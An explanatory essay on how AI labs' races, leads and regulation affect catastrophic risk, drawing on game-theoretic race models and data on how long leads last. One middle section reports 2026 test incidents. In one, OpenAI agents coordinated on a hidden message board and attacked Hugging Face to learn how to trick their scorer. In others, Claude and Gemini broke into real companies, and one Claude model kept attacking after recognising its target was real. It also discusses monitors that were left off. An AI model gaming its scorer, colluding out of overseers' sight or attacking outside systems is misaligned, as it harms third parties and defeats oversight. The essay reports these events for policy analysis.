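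*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) describes another of Sacks's challenges to the labs, that they don't need the government's permission to slow down. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma has a good reason to want a law before it slows down, but that doesn't explain why it would put off precautions that require little sacrifice.

Other critics expect regulatory capture to make the law too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so they fear that companies will go on taking the same risks "with a stamp of approval". A draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted in Congress, and that leaked in October, gives this worry some support. According to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a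 model only to prevent imminent catastrophe. One of the lobbyists later promised to revise it.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture explains the push for AI rules. He says real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. The leaked draft shows that some of the work on AI rules does happen in private, but it also counts against Sacks's theory. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with rules would be unlikely to promote a bill that limited the government's power to stop a model. Bullock suggests settling the question by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

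### China, and labs that slow down by themselves

President Trump argues that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. Sacks says China would win. Amodei replies that the United States can regulate its own labs and slow China's by denying them chips and protecting American secrets.

The strength of Trump's argument depends on how much of the American lead the rules would use up. Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months at most. A law that delayed American labs by three months once would leave at least some of a six-month lead. If it delayed them by three months every year and China did not slow down, the lead would disappear within two to four years. The long wait before using a new model is therefore a bigger risk to the lead than a test that takes a fortnight.

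Some safety rules would help in the race. If a lab trains a powerful model with poor security, someone else may steal it and use it. Since beginning its delay, Anthropic has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If those flaws would have let a foreign government steal the next model, fixing them was well worth six weeks. Being ahead also offers no protection if the leading lab's own model escapes.

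Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows that a lab can hold back a model without a law, but not that every lab will do so when it should. If each of five labs independently held back a dangerous model 95 per cent of the time, all five would do so only 77 per cent of the time.

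Zuckerberg's view is a stronger objection to slowing every lab equally, which would also hold back labs whose models are safe. Capability thresholds would avoid much of this problem, because a lab with adequate safeguards could continue. Labs would disagree about which safeguards were adequate, and under Amodei's plan a regulator would decide.

### Laws are slow and national

Amodei writes that in the years it can take Congress to act, AI could go from a toy to something like a country full of geniuses. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will want to act.

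Congress is slow, so it could give an agency the power to change the details of a law. The law could bar labs from exceeding a threshold without adequate safeguards, and the agency could revise the threshold every few months. That would work much better than writing today's tests into a statute, though a hostile president could still appoint officials who never use their powers. State laws provide some protection while Congress debates, but Trump has tried to remove that protection through an executive order that set up a task force to challenge the laws in court.

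A country can also influence foreign labs by setting rules for access to its market. A Chinese lab that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act, and an American law could work the same way. But this gives a government little power over an open-weight model that a foreign lab has already put online, since the people who download it may not intend to obey the law.

### Safety outside the model

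In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model's output is dangerous depends largely on who uses it and for what purpose. The model usually has no access to this information, so they think people often make a mistake by looking for safety in the model itself.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or installing harmful software. The text may be an ordinary request to open a document. The danger is in the attachment or the linked website, which the criminal can add later. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse thousands of honest office workers. An email filter can inspect the link and the sender, so it is much better placed to stop the attack.

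Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. They also want testers to focus on giving early warning. If a lab finds that its model can do something dangerous, others should assume that criminals will soon have a model that can do it too, and start preparing.

The argument is weaker when a system causes harm and no criminal is involved. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and a better-trained model might not have done so. But a stronger test environment would also have contained the agents, and better security at Hugging Face might have kept them out. A lab therefore needs to work on both the model and its surroundings, especially when it doesn't fully understand the model.

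### Time to prepare

If a dangerous capability is going to spread, a leading lab that holds it back mainly gives other people time to prepare. At first only a few companies can afford to build a model with a given capability, but the cost falls until many people can. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Stopping everyone from building such a model after that would take very intrusive surveillance. Toner would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

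Software flaws are a good example. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved in 2026 that frontier AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity". According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. Anyone may later be able to find the same flaws with a downloaded open-weight model. Until then, the software's makers can use the leading model to find and fix them.

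Suppose a lab's model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on 10 million computers. The maker takes four weeks to write a fix, and after that, half of the computers still unprotected install it every four weeks. If an open-weight model can find the flaw 24 weeks after the lab does, users have had 20 weeks to install the fix. The number of unprotected computers has halved five times, to about 312,500.

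| Time before others can find the flaw | Half of the rest install the fix every | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 10,000,000 |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 2,500,000 |
| 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 625,000 |
| 24 weeks | 4 weeks | 312,500 |

A 12-week buffer leaves 2.5 million computers exposed. If people install the fix twice as fast, the same buffer leaves only 625,000 exposed, and if nobody installs it, the buffer protects no computers. Governments and software makers can therefore make a lab's restraint much more valuable, for example by turning on automatic updates or paying hospitals to replace old equipment.

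In 2017, many computer users wasted a two-month head start on attackers. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March, but many users had not installed it by 12 May, even though it was free. That day, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 34 per cent of NHS trusts in England. Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program.

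A lab's restraint helps other people only if the lab tells them about the danger. If it withholds a model without saying why, software makers have no reason to hurry to fix their flaws, and they will be just as unprepared when a rival builds a similar model. The lab can give the details of each flaw to the company that can fix it and tell the public only that the danger exists. Amodei's incident-reporting rules and independent testers could help with this.

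### When there is no time to adapt

Some defences take much longer to deploy than a software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine for it in December, by which time more than a million people had died. Companies can copy a software fix millions of times at almost no cost, but factories have to make each dose of a vaccine and someone has to inject it. A few months' warning that open-weight models will soon help people design viruses would not be enough to protect everyone.

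Making an attack harder might be enough. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and governments can require them to. Hospitals can store masks, and building owners can install better air filters. These measures work against any new virus, natural or engineered, so governments can begin before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. They would reduce the number of deaths but would not prevent an outbreak, so the case for keeping the most dangerous abilities out of models that anyone can download would still be strong.

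Adaptation is least convincing as a response to a system that people cannot control. Societies usually learn to live with a technology by suffering accidents and correcting the causes. If the first serious accident disempowers or kills everyone, nobody will be able to correct its cause. This is a reason to prevent such a system from being built. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

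Amodei opposes a pause, but he accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need much stricter rules than he proposed in June. A regulator would have to recognise that point before a lab passed it, using the same kind of tests that Astra could often spot.

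## Does the outcome depend on the most careless lab or the most careful one?

How the labs' risks combine partly determines whether a careful leading lab, an agreement among the labs or a law would do the most good.

### Adding up the risks

Real labs probably aren't equally dangerous, as the five imaginary labs in the first section were. Suppose instead that four of the five each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and that the fifth is careless and has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, so that one lab's failure doesn't affect another's chance of failing, the chance that no lab fails in a given year is 0.995⁴ × 0.9, or 88.2 per cent, which leaves an 11.8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

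| What changes | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% |
| One careful lab halves its own risk | 11.6% |
| One careful lab removes its own risk completely | 11.3% |
| All four careful labs halve their risk | 10.9% |
| Only the careless lab halves its risk | 6.9% |
| All five labs halve their risk | 5.9% |

A careful lab's work on its own systems barely reduces the total risk, because those systems add so little to it. But suppose the lab publishes a method that halves the risk at any lab that uses it. If all five labs use it, the total falls to 5.9 per cent, about 26 times the reduction the lab could achieve by halving only its own risk. Most of this improvement depends on the careless lab. The total is still 10.9 per cent if only the other four use the method, or if all five use it but the careless lab then feels safe enough to double the risks it takes.

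Like the sixth lab in the earlier example, the careful lab matters mainly through its effect on others, and that effect can be harmful. Suppose the careful lab halves its own risk, but its success makes its rivals hurry, and each rival's risk rises by a tenth. The careless lab's risk goes from 10 per cent to 11, and the total risk rises to 12.7 per cent. Even if only the careless lab hurries, an increase in its risk from 10 per cent to about 10.23 is enough to cancel the careful lab's improvement, and such a small change would be very hard to detect.

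In this example, every lab's work lowers the total risk a little, so safety is not strictly a weakest-link good. Halving any lab's risk lowers the total by slightly less than the amount removed. The careless lab matters most only because it has far more risk to remove, so the answer depends on how unequal the labs' risks actually are.

Assuming independence makes little difference to these figures. The total would be 10 per cent if the careful labs failed only in years when the careless one did, and 12 per cent if no two labs ever failed in the same year. Independence matters more when several labs have similar risks, because a shared fault could then account for much of the total.

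### Different dangers, different patterns

A criminal who wants an AI model's help can choose among all the models able to do the job, and will probably pick the one with the fewest safeguards. Misuse therefore follows the weakest-link pattern, but only among models that are capable enough. Suppose four labs' models refuse to help someone break into a bank, and a fifth lab's model agrees but isn't good enough at it. The four refusals matter a great deal until the fifth model improves, and much less after that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and people may use them to carry out attacks on purpose.

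A thief also needs only one copy of a model. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of theft is 1 per cent at two of them and 20 per cent at the third. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 21.6 per cent, nearly all of it because of the third lab. But if one of the well-protected labs has a much better model, a thief who wants that model has to get past that lab's security, however poor security is elsewhere. A lab that is ahead can therefore do a lot to prevent the theft of its model by itself, at least until the others catch up.

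Loss of control is more like the flood wall, since a system that escapes from any lab can reach people everywhere. The damage depends on how capable the system is. Amodei wrote in September that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's guess, but if he is right, a careless lab a year behind the leaders could cause the same disaster a year later, even if every leader had avoided it.

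AI that speeds up AI research becomes a danger to everyone when the first lab starts building systems faster than people can check them. Suppose three labs would reach that point in 12, 14 and 18 months. If the leader waits six months, the danger comes only two months later, because the second lab now gets there first. If the second lab also waits six months, the danger comes the full six months later. A fairly careful lab two months behind the leader therefore affects this danger far more than a careless one five years behind. Amodei thinks this kind of acceleration is starting across the industry, so if the leader needed to wait, other labs probably would too.

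Safety research, such as the method for detecting deception in the first section, is closest to a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in formal verification might also be best-shot goods, and would concentrate resources on a few such problems. They treat monitoring as a weakest-link good, which has to exist wherever people build or use AI, just as disease control requires surveillance in every country. They also think common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties, just as the rules that removed ozone-damaging chemicals from aerosols did.

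### How careful are the careful labs?

It is hard to know whether any real lab belongs with the four careful ones in the example. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks. That year, AI systems from all four reached real companies or services during tests.

The most serious case began on 8 July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which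 hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They suspected that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't help them.

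It did affect outsiders. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into someone's program on the cloud service Modal, though Wijk and colleagues say the agents did not break into Modal's own systems. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed, and the tests resumed.

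The investigators' counts are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of how careless OpenAI had been. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact confidential details, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read it.

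OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, it took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers in about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

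A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they were not. Anthropic therefore considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the newest of the three models, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. The newest model's better behaviour is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison.

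Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. It guessed a password in one case and found login details on public websites in the others. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time and that no announcement had been needed because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google also said the companies suffered no harm, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Meta disclosed a similar case but said its AI had neither escaped from a secure test environment nor carried out an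 advanced attack.

These cases are weak evidence of which lab is most careless. A lab that reviews 141,006 runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks. No Chinese lab is among the four, but that could mean the Chinese labs had no such incidents, did not look for them or did not report them. The models got out while the labs were testing them for dangerous hacking skills. A lab that skipped those tests would have avoided these accidents but would know less about what its models could do.

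The break-ins are a reason to doubt that labs with good reputations have almost no risk left to remove, though nobody can work out the chance of a catastrophe from a few break-ins that did little damage. Suppose the four careful labs in the example each have a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 0.5 per cent. The total risk is then 26.7 per cent, and one of them can reduce it to 24.8 per cent by halving its own risk. That reduction of 1.9 percentage points is almost nine times as large as before. If the leading labs are less safe than people thought, each of them can do more good by fixing its own systems.

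The incidents also suggest that the labs' risks are not independent. Irregular was involved in cases at all four companies, though the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI ran itself. A mistake at one supplier can expose several labs at once, and correcting it can help them all. If the four labs' 5 per cent risks all came from the same fault, so that they always failed together, the total chance of catastrophe would be 14.5 per cent. Correcting that fault would lower the total to 10 per cent, which is the careless lab's own risk.

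### When one lab's work protects the others

Defenders of the careful-lab strategy can point to a case in which one lab's openness about its own failure seems to have made several of its rivals safer. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later, found all three incidents by the following day, and told Irregular on 27 July. ETV Bharat reports that Irregular informed the affected labs in late July and later said it had fixed every known problem on its side.

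This was an easy case, however, because searching old test records is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, and no lab wants its agents to break into other companies. Hugging Face had also made the break-in public five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI's disclosure is only weak evidence that labs will volunteer embarrassing information. Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar reviews, and Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but a lab that ignored them would face no penalty.

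Fixing software can also protect people who have nothing to do with the labs. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in a program for managing software packages, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the program's maker. A fix could protect every other company that runs the program, no matter which lab's agents might attack it.

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a clearer case of labs sharing a safety tool. It hides a mark in AI-generated images and other material so that software can recognise them later. In May 2026 OpenAI and Google both announced they were expanding its use, according to Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy. OpenAI could use Google's method instead of inventing its own, which is the advantage of a best-shot good. But a forger can choose a model that adds no mark, so the absence of a mark proves little unless nearly every lab uses one. SynthID also doesn't stop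 a stolen model or an escaped agent.

Methods for controlling agents would matter more, and OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI has had the chance to improve the monitors since the attack. It had also left off other protections that its customers' models have. In later experiments, restoring the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test.

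Some protections were left off to learn what the models could do without them, a kind of test that both OpenAI and Anthropic run. Such tests are safe only if the test environment contains the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A monitor that only watches need not interfere with such a test, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured the models' abilities.

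Inventing a good monitor is therefore a best-shot problem, but using it is a weakest-link problem, even inside a single company. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. A rival can read about the monitor, decide that it takes too much computing power, and test its own agents without it.

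## How long a lead lasts and how much safety it buys

A lab that runs extra monitors or waits for a test to finish uses up some of its lead. Mathematical models of AI races show how much caution a lead allows, and rankings of AI models give a rough idea of how long real leads last.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because the race is over.

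A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower then wins, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses:

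s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. How much safety a lead allows therefore depends on how badly the follower wants to win.

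### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

Now suppose neither team knows its own ability or the other's. Each team's ability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The two teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals this loss, at s = µ/(2e). With n teams, each wins only one time in n, so the loss from cutting safety is only ε/n, and s falls to µ/(ne).

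Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own ability but not their rivals'. This table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
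| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and in a race of five, a weak team is unlikely to beat the other four. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

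Surprisingly, a race is safest when the teams don't know their positions. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Labs that watch each other's scores every week know far more than that about their positions.

### Luck, and laggards who gamble

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the lower score sometimes wins. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning by less, so both states take more care.

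When states learn each other's positions, those that are far apart relax and those that are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless luck matters so little that a small lead almost guarantees victory. When the calming effect is stronger, states are safer knowing everyone's abilities than knowing only their own, though knowing no one's is still at least as safe as knowing only their own.

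They give the example of the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a lab in third place can also lose control of a system. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each lab sees its rival's success as no better than a disaster, and neither knows its own ability. Each then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, since a lab that expects to lose has little reason to prevent a disaster it considers no worse than its rival's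 success.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard's willingness to use a risky technology depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is to the leader. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close is willing to use it while still behind, so a short lead over such a rival can be more dangerous for both than no lead.

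*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. People played a two-player race in which they could develop AI safely or unsafely, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. But players who cause a disaster in a game don't suffer a real one, so this is weak evidence of what a company's board would do.

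### When safer technology invites more risk

If a lead gives a lab time to discover a better safety method, rivals may use the method to go faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Trager and four co-authors. In the model, a company can choose a more powerful system with higher risk or a less powerful one with lower risk. A safety breakthrough reduces the risk at each level of power, but competition then pushes companies towards more powerful systems.

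Suppose a company can release a modest system with a 4 per cent chance of disaster or an ambitious one with an 8 per cent chance. It is willing to accept a 4 per cent risk, so it releases the modest one. A breakthrough then halves both risks. The company can now release the ambitious system at 4 per cent, and if competition pushes it to, the public is no safer than before. A larger breakthrough that cut both risks to a quarter of their original levels would leave the ambitious system at 2 per cent and make everyone safer.

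According to Modeling Cooperation, safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already near the limit of what they can build. A reckless company that was already releasing the ambitious system can't switch to a more powerful one, so even a small safety breakthrough helps. Halving the risk takes it from 8 per cent to 4.

This is a reason to doubt that a shared safety method will reduce risk as much as its inventors expect, but hardly a reason to keep the method secret. Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely that a safety breakthrough would increase total risk in practice. Similarly, people who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but they are still safer than without them.

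### Four kinds of race

A leader will use its lead for safety only if it prefers pausing to racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for two states that could build superintelligence. In the model, a state that pauses to maximise safety causes no catastrophe but is slower than one that races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both.

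Four kinds of race can result:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause, because catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it.
- In "Preemption", both race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

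An example based on their formulas shows how a lead can turn one kind of race into another. Suppose the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If the states are equally capable, they are in a Trust race, so a joint pause would hold if each expected the other to pause. If one state instead has a large enough lead to win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, it will pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard will race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. If the laggard wins this way, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, which makes the overall chance about 5.7 per cent.

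That is better than the 15 per cent chance if both raced, but worse than the joint pause that two equal states could have agreed to. The lead makes the leader careful, but it also makes the laggard reckless. If catastrophe were four times as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard would pause too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, which makes a pause more plausible. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Their model also has two states that each choose only once, whereas labs can change their minds every month.

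*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. Racing makes sense for a player convinced that somebody else will cause the same catastrophe anyway, since it will suffer the loss whether it races or not. It makes less sense for a leader whose pause would delay the danger.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

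In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two labs that can each change speed at any time. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the labs' top speed, and that there is no danger until the best AI model gets ahead of what safety research can handle. After that, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both labs' profits.

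In the model, the labs' behaviour depends on how dangerous it is for capabilities to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome found. If it is moderate, both racing and holding back are stable. If it is high, racing at full speed is not stable, because the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never will.

When the danger has a constant rate, λ, racing forever is stable only if λ ≤ (1 − g)α, and holding back together is stable only if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the labs' top speed, α measures how fast a lab's profits grow with its own progress, and β measures how fast they shrink with its rival's. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the labs' top speed, these boundaries are 1 and 0.5. If safety research moves at three-quarters of top speed, they fall to 0.5 and 0.25, so the labs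 will hold back when the danger is half as high.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Trager's it tempts companies to take more risk. One reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's labs always know the safe limit and stay just below it. Real labs don't know that limit, so they may respond to any good news about safety by speeding up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader starts with a small lead, right at the safe limit. If the leader slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe from then on. If the rival never slows down, the leader is safe only briefly and loses its lead, and its expected profit is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. A leader that has already gone far beyond the safe limit may not wait, because safety would take too long to catch up.

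### How long real leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

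Those figures are for models, and a lab can keep the lead by releasing a model that beats its own previous one. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the lead has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4's release. Each lead therefore lasted roughly three months on average, including GPT-4's long one. The average is approximate because Globaia doesn't date its count.

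Changes in first place can also make leads look more meaningful than they are. A model can take first place by beating the previous best by half a point, a difference users wouldn't notice. Epoch gives a range of uncertainty for each score, and some of the 17 changes may fall within it.

Other labs are further behind, but not by years. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That seven-month average is near the lower end of Amodei's estimate of at most six to 12 months.

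The four-month gap for open-weight models matters most for misuse. For an accident inside a lab, the relevant gap is between the leader and its nearest competitor, which is usually the shortest gap.

### What the time would buy

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, and even one year is more than seven times the median stay at the top of Epoch's index.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety work removes. The economist Li Gan assumes a rate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At that rate, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. This table applies the same rate to the leads that Epoch measured and to Amodei's estimate.

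| Extra time for safety work | Comparable with | Danger left at later stages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median model's stay at the top | 87% |
| 4 months | Average open-weight lag | 71% |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag | 55% |
| 1 year | Amodei's lower figure | 36% |
| 2 years | Amodei's higher figure | 13% |

Seven weeks helps, but it removes only about an eighth of the danger. The true figures could be very different, because Gan chose the rate to fit a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, two years would still leave 36 per cent of the danger. The table also leaves out the harm that a lab's existing models may cause while it waits.

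A lab can also use a lead more efficiently than by pausing. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety. If it quadruples the safety share to 20 per cent, it learns about safety one and a half times as fast. If the extra computing power comes from capability research, Gan's formulas imply that the whole period would last about 20 months instead of 18. The lab would lose two months of its lead but gain 30 months' worth of safety learning instead of 18.

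That is encouraging, because real labs sometimes have a two-month lead. But it depends on extra computers speeding up safety research, and some problems may need new ideas or long experiments instead. It also makes only one lab safer. Gan estimates that even requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 per cent to 53.6 per cent if the labs could still race.

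In the same model, a speed limit does far more for safety. Three racing labs finish the period in 18 months. Under a rule that set the best common pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. If only one lab adopted that pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit would be lost. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project as inputs, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than either figure alone.

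### What could lengthen a lead

Extra computing power may extend a lab's lead by less than people expect. Gan assumes that a lab must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. If two labs start level and one has twice the research computing power, that lab finishes in 18 months and the other in about 22. A company could therefore spend billions on chips to gain about four months.

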